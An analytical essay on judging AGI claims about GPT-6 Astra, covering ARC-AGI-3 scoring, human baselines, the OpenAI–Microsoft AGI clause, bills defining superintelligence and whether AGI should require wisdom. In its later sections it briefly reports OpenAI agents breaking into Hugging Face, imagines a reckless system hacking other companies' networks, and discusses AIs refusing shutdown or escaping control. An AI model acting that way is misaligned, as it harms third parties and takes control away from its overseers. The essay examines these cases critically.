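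At the launch Brockman went further, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought it "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) noted that he also left readers to decide whether it qualified. His personal belief doesn't establish which humans Astra has matched, or on which tasks.

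Three days later, Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and he offered even less evidence that could be checked. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. He also promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), while OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day. Huang had already announced AGI once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). Popularity doesn't show that a system matches any human, and Huang has a commercial interest in the claim because his company sells the chips.

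AGI Society tried to supply the missing evidence by assessing Astra against tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It concluded that no AGI test is generally accepted. The proposals range from Turing's imitation game to ten tasks chosen by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Researchers hadn't tried Astra on many of these tests, and for the imitation game, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

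OpenAI reported many other scores for Astra, including 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These percentages don't show whether Astra is at human level unless people have taken the same tests, because a skilled office worker might score 30 per cent on AutomationBench or 95 per cent.

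AGI Society also warned against giving Astra credit for another system's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped formalise and verify it. Crediting Astra with the proof would be like crediting an ordinary person with everything humanity has discovered.

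OpenAI's Noam Brown made a more specific claim in November, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Brown used a very demanding standard, the best humans, but claimed that the model surpassed it only in some domains. Deep Blue surpassed the best human in one domain, chess, in 1997. Thezvi also found the model very intelligent but poor at working out what its users wanted.

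### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores mean

ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, which makes it more useful for judging these claims than most of the tests OpenAI cited. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each environment has several levels, and the later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, explains that testers score each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the number the system took, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels score nothing, and a cap limits the extra credit for beating the baseline. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent.

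According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the provider's adapter. A harness is the software through which a model acts. The standard one is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The provider's adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories.

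OpenAI had already found that memory makes a large difference to scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action and eventually lost access to its oldest moves as well. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public environments rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

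The standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. After Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two results came from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in which The Next Web admits making the same mistake, gives 62.7 against 7.8 per cent as the like-for-like comparison. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember their plans from one move to the next and would do much worse if they couldn't. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to manage with the standard harness.

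Several different human figures also appear in discussions of the test.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | Environments that at least two human testers solved |
| 42 per cent | Human attempts at the 25 public environments that completed every level |
| 48 per cent | OpenAI's estimate of the average human tester's score, on the same scale as the AI scores |
| 96 per cent | Levels on which Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline |

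ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the environments, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public environments. All ten people who tried one environment solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Altogether, 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) succeeded.

A pseudonymous online critic, momom2, calls the contrast between 100 per cent for humans and less than 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result. The criticism is fair to the extent that the two figures measure different things. The human figure is the share of environments that somebody solved, while the AI figure is an efficiency score. OpenAI estimates that the average human score comparable to the AI's 0.5 per cent was about 48 per cent. That estimate is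 for the public environments, which are easier than the private ones used for the official AI scores, but the gap in March was still very large.

By September the gap had reversed. Even Astra's lower score, 62.7 per cent, was above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and that score came from harder environments.

With the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and needed on average about half as many actions. This is more impressive than it may appear, because the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only those players who completed it. On the hardest levels, the median tester never finished.

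In a comment on OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His colleague Mike Knoop said there wasn't enough evidence to call Astra AGI. Both can be right, because the benchmark's environments have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of life has neither. If AGI requires learning as efficiently as people do, failing at simple games is strong evidence that a system isn't AGI, but succeeding at them doesn't show that it can learn everything else.

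### How human baselines go wrong

Small samples are the most obvious weakness. About ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 environment, and the baseline for a late level can depend on very few of them. In one environment, only two of 14 players completed the last level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline, but switched to the median after finding that a lucky early choice could set a standard that later players had little chance of matching. All the testers came to one centre in San Francisco, so they may not represent adults elsewhere.

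People and AI systems also worked under different limits. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that testers asked people to finish within 20 minutes and stopped them after 30, but stopped AI systems after five times the baseline number of actions. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a system can reason at length before each move without lowering its score.

Astra's advantage over people depends on which resource one counts. It used fewer actions, but its run with the adapter cost about $18,800 for 55 environments, or roughly $340 each. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt, before bonuses. A definition that requires a system to learn "as efficiently as a human" has to specify whether this means actions, time, energy or money.

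Payment can affect how hard people try. Testers received between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each environment they solved. A few testers quickly abandoned hard environments for easier ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the payments, and the researchers excluded their sessions. This was reasonable if the aim was to measure what people can do, but it raised the human results. A larger bonus might have raised them further.

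Tools can make a comparison unfair in either direction. In another trial, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game, it wrote software to find routes and predict guards' movements. Human testers had no such software, or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats those results as the combined performance of Astra and its tools. The people who build a harness can also put their own knowledge into it. With a harness designed at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one environment but stayed at zero on another.

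Familiarity with a test can inflate anyone's score. ARC Prize didn't use results from logged-in online players as a baseline, because some of them might have played the games anonymously before their recorded "first" attempt. Prior exposure is harder to rule out for AI systems. In an earlier ARC test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's number code for colours without being given it, which suggests it had seen ARC puzzles during training. ARC Prize now keeps most environments private and makes them different from the public ones. This makes memorisation less likely, but a company could still train a model on large numbers of similar games.

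A robotics test from November 2026 shows how easily people make unequal comparisons. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that nine AI models each tried to control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts, but no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. Almost any adult can load a washing machine by hand, but few could do it by writing code for a robot with three-fingered hands, so the result doesn't show how far the models are from human level at the task they were given.

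Readers can correct for some of these problems if researchers report how they tested people. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and any differences between their conditions and the AI system's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports against the standard and found that the reports included many details inconsistently and left out a few altogether.

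ARC Prize has published most of this information, along with recordings of all 342 attempts at the public environments. Its participant counts differ, with 486 in the technical report and 458 in the separate account of the human study. But outsiders can use the recordings to calculate an average human score, as OpenAI did, which revealed the limits of the "100 per cent" figure.

### What better measurement could settle

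Some disagreements about Astra concern facts that nobody has measured yet. Researchers could calculate the average person's score on the private environments, test whether Astra does equally well on games of a completely different kind, and have people control the simulated robot the way the models do. They could also check Brockman's prediction about "most people's AGI threshold" by asking a representative sample of people what they would require and then testing for it.

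Detailed human records can also help locate a system's weaknesses without making humans the definition of intelligence. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) suggests using records of where people go wrong and change their approach on ARC puzzles as "diagnostic references rather than normative definitions of reasoning".

Experiments cannot determine whether AGI should mean matching an average adult, a team of experts or the best person in every field. Nor can they determine whether a person's tools count as part of the person, or whether a machine should be more reliable than the people it replaces. Two people could agree on every score Astra has received and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one accepts Legg's definition and the other accepts ARC Prize's.

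## What a definition of AGI should be used for

Two people who disagree about whether Astra is AGI don't need to settle the question until something depends on the answer. A definition might be used to set a research goal, decide when a contract ends, determine which systems a law covers, or warn people that a system is dangerous. Researchers can work towards a vague goal for decades, but a judge has to decide whether a law covers a particular system.

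### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is a bad goal for the field. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "illusion of consensus", in which researchers use the same word and wrongly assume they want the same thing. Another is the "goal lottery", in which luck or money determines what the field pursues. Their example of the goal lottery is OpenAI's Charter, which they think reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones.

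They also think a vague goal leads to bad science, because an imprecise claim is hard to refute. If a company calls its new model a step towards AGI, it is unclear what result would prove the company wrong. The word "general" adds to the confusion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings it has in machine learning, including doing many kinds of task, being trainable for any task, and handling data not seen in training. They warn that developers can rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for. They call this "generality debt", because the postponed decisions take more work later.

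Some researchers would replace the goal of AGI with many specific goals and let a wider range of people help choose them. Medicine already works somewhat like this. The hope of curing cancer attracts money and students, but researchers test particular drugs on particular tumours, and a trial can show that a drug doesn't work.

However, separate special-purpose programs could meet every goal on a list of specific goals, a loophole that Nilsson had to close in his employment test. The best answer is to make learning new tasks one of the goals, as ARC Prize has tried to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are "somewhat skeptical" of ARC's tests because media attention encourages researchers to chase high scores. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is even vaguer than AGI.

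A research goal doesn't need a threshold. Researchers can try to make systems learn from fewer examples without deciding how few an AGI would need. They can also use human performance to measure progress without planning to stop at human level.

### Values in the definition

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence, like health and well-being, is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone "brave", for example, describes how that person behaves in danger and also praises the behavior. They conclude that every definition of AGI depends on a view about what is valuable or which goals are worthwhile, even if it doesn't state one.

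The differences between proposed tests for AGI support this. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. A system could pass the second test and fail the first, and no experiment could determine which test measures the more important ability.

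Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find a similar choice in a 2023 article by the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They accepted that the models made arithmetic and factual mistakes, but didn't explain why avoiding them mattered less than translating or writing code.

A definition of AGI can leave out an ability without implying that the ability is worthless. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, can exclude physical skills simply because they want to measure something else. But a measurement can influence decisions that its designers didn't have in mind. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point to the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars. Engineers presented the levels as a common vocabulary, but critics argue that they also promote a single vision of the future of transport, designed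 by experts and centred on technology. A widely used AGI score could similarly lead companies to neglect the abilities it left out.

The word "every" is harder to defend. Anyone who uses Legg and Hutter's formula has to choose a reference machine, and that choice is arbitrary but hardly political or ethical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a better argument about the formula's basic idea, that intelligence means success at achieving goals, whatever they are. This idea separates intelligence from the judgment of whether a goal is worth pursuing, and they think people with different values could reasonably disagree about whether to separate the two.

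A definition can contain value choices and still allow exact measurement. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten domains a weight of 10 per cent, and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent. If memory storage counted for 30 per cent and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44 per cent. If mathematics counted for 30 per cent instead, it would score 67 per cent. All three totals come from the same test results, and anyone can check them. Publishing the weights makes it easy to see when people disagree about how much memory and mathematics matter.

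Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would accept much of this reply. They want people to state value choices openly so that others can object, and they don't regard the choices themselves as a flaw. Their argument is therefore a reason to publish the weights and explain their purpose, not to give up measuring.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft contract

A contract needs a test that two companies with opposite interests can both apply. For years, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI included a clause that would end some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too vague for a contract, since the companies could have argued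 for years about what counts as "most economically valuable work".

Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about a more concrete test. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This test has little to do with intelligence. A narrow program that chose which advertisements people see might pass, and a brilliant system might fail if it had many cheap competitors. The test's advantage is that accountants know how to estimate profits.

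In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration that it had reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI.

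OpenAI therefore stood to save money, and Microsoft to lose it, if the panel verified AGI. An independent panel was a sensible way to stop either company from deciding alone. But the panel would still have needed a definition, and the announcement didn't include one. In February 2026, the companies said the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged.

Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI separated the payments from AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI would continue to share revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause is dead. This is an inference from a short summary of the agreement, but there is little doubt about the payments.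 OpenAI's payments to Microsoft didn't depend on whether Brockman was right when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September.

A date like the end of 2030 is much easier to use than a definition of AGI because both companies can agree on when it has passed. The cap also protects OpenAI if its revenue becomes very large, without anyone having to decide whether AGI was the cause.

### AGI and superintelligence in law

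How precise a legal definition has to be depends on what the law does with it. The United States' annual defence policy law for fiscal year 2026, the National Defense Authorization Act, mentions AGI without defining it. The relevant section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), creates a Pentagon committee to develop policy for advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and to study whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. The committee has to report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

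An earlier bill for a very similar committee, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), did define AGI, as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". When DefenseScoop (2025) reported on the later version, it used IBM's description, which requires a system to match or exceed people "across any task". If there were 1,000 tasks, the Senate bill would require success at 501 of them, and IBM's description would require all 1,000. The difference probably matters little for a committee that only has to study the subject, because its members can explain in their report what they mean by AGI.

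A vague definition is a more serious problem in a law that punishes people. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, classes a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

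Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a much narrower definition a year earlier, in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A superintelligent system would need all of the following characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it had them:

- It can work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
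- It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

A system that matched people at most tasks but couldn't alter itself would be superintelligent under Sanders and Casar's definition but not under Hawley and Blumenthal's, unless someone could easily give it that ability. A system that could disempower humanity through cyberattacks but was bad at most other things would also meet only Sanders and Casar's definition.

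Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with or how many domains make a broad range. If Chen and colleagues are right that language models already match people at almost all cognitive tasks, existing models may already meet the condition, and the dispute over Astra could become a criminal case. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, however, describes the proposed definition as AI that "surpasses" human abilities across most fields, which would exclude a system that was only as good as people. The House and Senate versions of the bill are both in committee.

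Some duties in these bills depend on how much computing was used to train a system rather than on a comparison with humans. Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers to take part in government testing if they trained a system with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would fine them at least $1 million a day if they refused. According to The Standard, the House version of the ban would also pause the development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new department had safety rules in place.

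Developers know how much computing power they have used, so they can tell whether such a rule applies to them. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a system can do, and better training methods could produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Both bills therefore provide ways to update their limits.

Official terms can also lose their connection with human ability. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in most new documents. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the new term covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for given human objectives. An ordinary spam filter fits this description. The order also calls for a new statutory definition, so the meaning may change. For now, "superintelligence"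 in a Senate bill and "Super Intelligence" in an agency's report refer to very different sets of systems.

A June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) uses humans as a standard of resemblance rather than ability. Its definition includes systems designed to "think or act like a human", as well as those that solve tasks requiring "human-like" perception or planning. A clumsy chatbot might qualify because it imitates people, while a system that far exceeded human ability by very different methods would have to qualify under another part of the definition.

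### Human level as a warning of danger

The bills use human level partly because their sponsors expect AI to be dangerous at that point. But a warning that depends on AI matching people at everything may come too late, because a system can do serious damage with only a few abilities. An AI that can't appreciate a poem may still be able to shut down a power grid, so a system's weaknesses are reassuring only if they would make harm harder.

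Machines also don't need to copy the skills that people use for a task. When computers first beat the best chess players, the players probably still had better intuition about positions, but the computers searched enough moves to make up for it. Go programs later beat the best humans despite a flaw that much weaker players could exploit once they knew about it. Someone who had listed the skills a person needs to beat a champion, and waited for a machine to acquire them all, would have missed when machines overtook people.

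Research on AI itself is a more important case. If AI could do nine-tenths of the work in a research project almost instantly, and people did the remaining tenth at their usual speed, the project would go about ten times as fast, even though the AI couldn't replace a researcher. But one system that worked exactly like a human researcher, at the same speed and cost, would help no more than hiring another person. The effect of human-level AI depends on how fast it runs and how many copies people can afford, and comparing its abilities with a person's doesn't measure either.

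Capability thresholds do not require an overall comparison. A developer chooses a possible harm, identifies the ability that would make it much more likely, tests for that ability and adds safeguards when a system has it. OpenAI could place GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity while people were still arguing about whether it was AGI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders also cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

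Many thresholds still involve comparisons with people. A model's advice about biological weapons is more dangerous if it lets a novice do what previously required an expert, so testers need to know what novices and experts can do without it. A threshold for AI research might compare a system's work with an experienced engineer's. These comparisons also depend on which people testers choose, but they are easier than comparing a system with human intelligence as a whole. A tester can recruit biology students and biologists, give some of them access to the model and see how much it helps.

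The best argument for keeping a broad marker is that a list of thresholds covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. A very general system might do harm in a way nobody had tested for. "Human-level" is also easier to explain to the public than a dozen technical limits. A government could use both, setting specific thresholds for known dangers and reviewing any system with abilities broad enough to make surprises likely. This review would not require agreement on whether the system was AGI.

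### Similar scores and different values

A system that matches human performance may still have very different aims. In *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, Dolgikh (2024) warns against judging AGI on a human scale for this reason. He points out that some fish, like people and great apes, pass the mirror test by recognising their own reflections. It would be a mistake to conclude that these fish are as self-aware as humans.

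Dolgikh also argues that the values of autonomous systems may move away from human ones. He thinks a system has to adapt to a complicated environment by trying variations and keeping those that succeed, because nobody can describe such an environment completely. Any outside restriction might rule out the most successful variation, so systems that evolve freely will adapt best. They will learn to form their own intentions, because planning towards an outcome works well.

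Such a system would also keep reinterpreting its basic purpose. The drive to survive makes an animal look for food, but not for any particular food, and an animal that could eat only one thing would be worse off. Dolgikh thinks an AI system's purpose would have to be similarly open to interpretation. Because machines can change much faster than biological species, he expects any initial gap between their values and human values to grow.

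His mathematical step is correct but weak. The best result from a full set of options is at least as good as the best result from part of it, but it may be no better. Suppose ten strategies score from 1 to 10 and developers forbid the 3. The best remaining strategy still scores 10. Even if they forbid the 10, they may accept a 9 to avoid a disaster. The argument therefore applies mainly to systems that nobody restricts, and developers can choose not to build those.

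A difference in speed also doesn't establish a difference in direction, since a machine could change quickly and still care about people. Dolgikh accepts that this is possible but sees no strong argument for it. He adds that people might not like how even a benevolent system behaved. He presents the growing gap as a conjecture, and it goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. But his warning about tests doesn't depend on the conjecture, because a high score for reasoning is not evidence of good values in either people or machines.

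### Requiring wisdom

One response is to include good values or wisdom in the definition, as Sternberg does with adaptive intelligence. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could include judging which goals are worth pursuing. They worry that defining it only as skill at reaching goals will lead developers to build systems that serve their designers and can't question them. They instead imagine systems that could disagree with people about final goals.

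This approach is attractive because it gives developers a better target than human behaviour. If AGI only means matching people, a company can announce success with a system that has every human fault. Requiring wisdom as well would give the company more work to do before it could claim to have built AGI.

But a system that can reject bad instructions can also reject good ones. We would want an AI to refuse to help with a massacre, but not to refuse to shut down because it thought its work was too important. Sanders and Casar's summary lists subverting shutdown commands among the dangerous capabilities that a new federal agency would have developers remove. Whether the ability to dissent makes a system safer depends on its judgement and on what it does after disagreeing, since raising an objection is much less dangerous than acting on it.

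The main objection to requiring wisdom is that the definition would then exclude a capable and dangerous system. Suppose a system gets full marks in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, works for weeks without supervision, and does every kind of desk job better than skilled people, though it can't do physical work. It is also reckless, breaking into other companies' networks when it needs their data and ignoring any damage that doesn't affect its task.

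| Definition | Does the system qualify? | Does its recklessness matter? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, according to Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, with a score of 100 per cent | No |
| AGI, according to OpenAI's Charter | Yes, if desk jobs make up most economically valuable work | Only if the damage makes its work less valuable |
| Superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar | Yes, because it matches people across a broad range of tasks | No |
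| AGI, if the definition requires wisdom | No | Yes, it excludes the system |

Only the definition that requires wisdom fully accounts for the system's flaws and clearly excludes the system from counting as AGI. That exclusion is reasonable for a research goal, because the developers should not think they have finished. It would be disastrous in a law that regulated only AGI, because the system would be exempt due to its recklessness, and a company could avoid regulation by making its products less wise. A threshold for hacking ability would cover the system without requiring anyone to judge its wisdom.

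Wisdom could instead be a condition for releasing a powerful system. Driving laws work similarly. People must show that they can drive safely to get a licence, but traffic rules also apply to unlicensed drivers. A regulator could cover every system above certain capability thresholds and let companies release only those that had shown good judgement in tests. People with different values would disagree about what counts as good judgement, and the regulator would have to decide, but reckless systems would be subject to the rules in the meantime.
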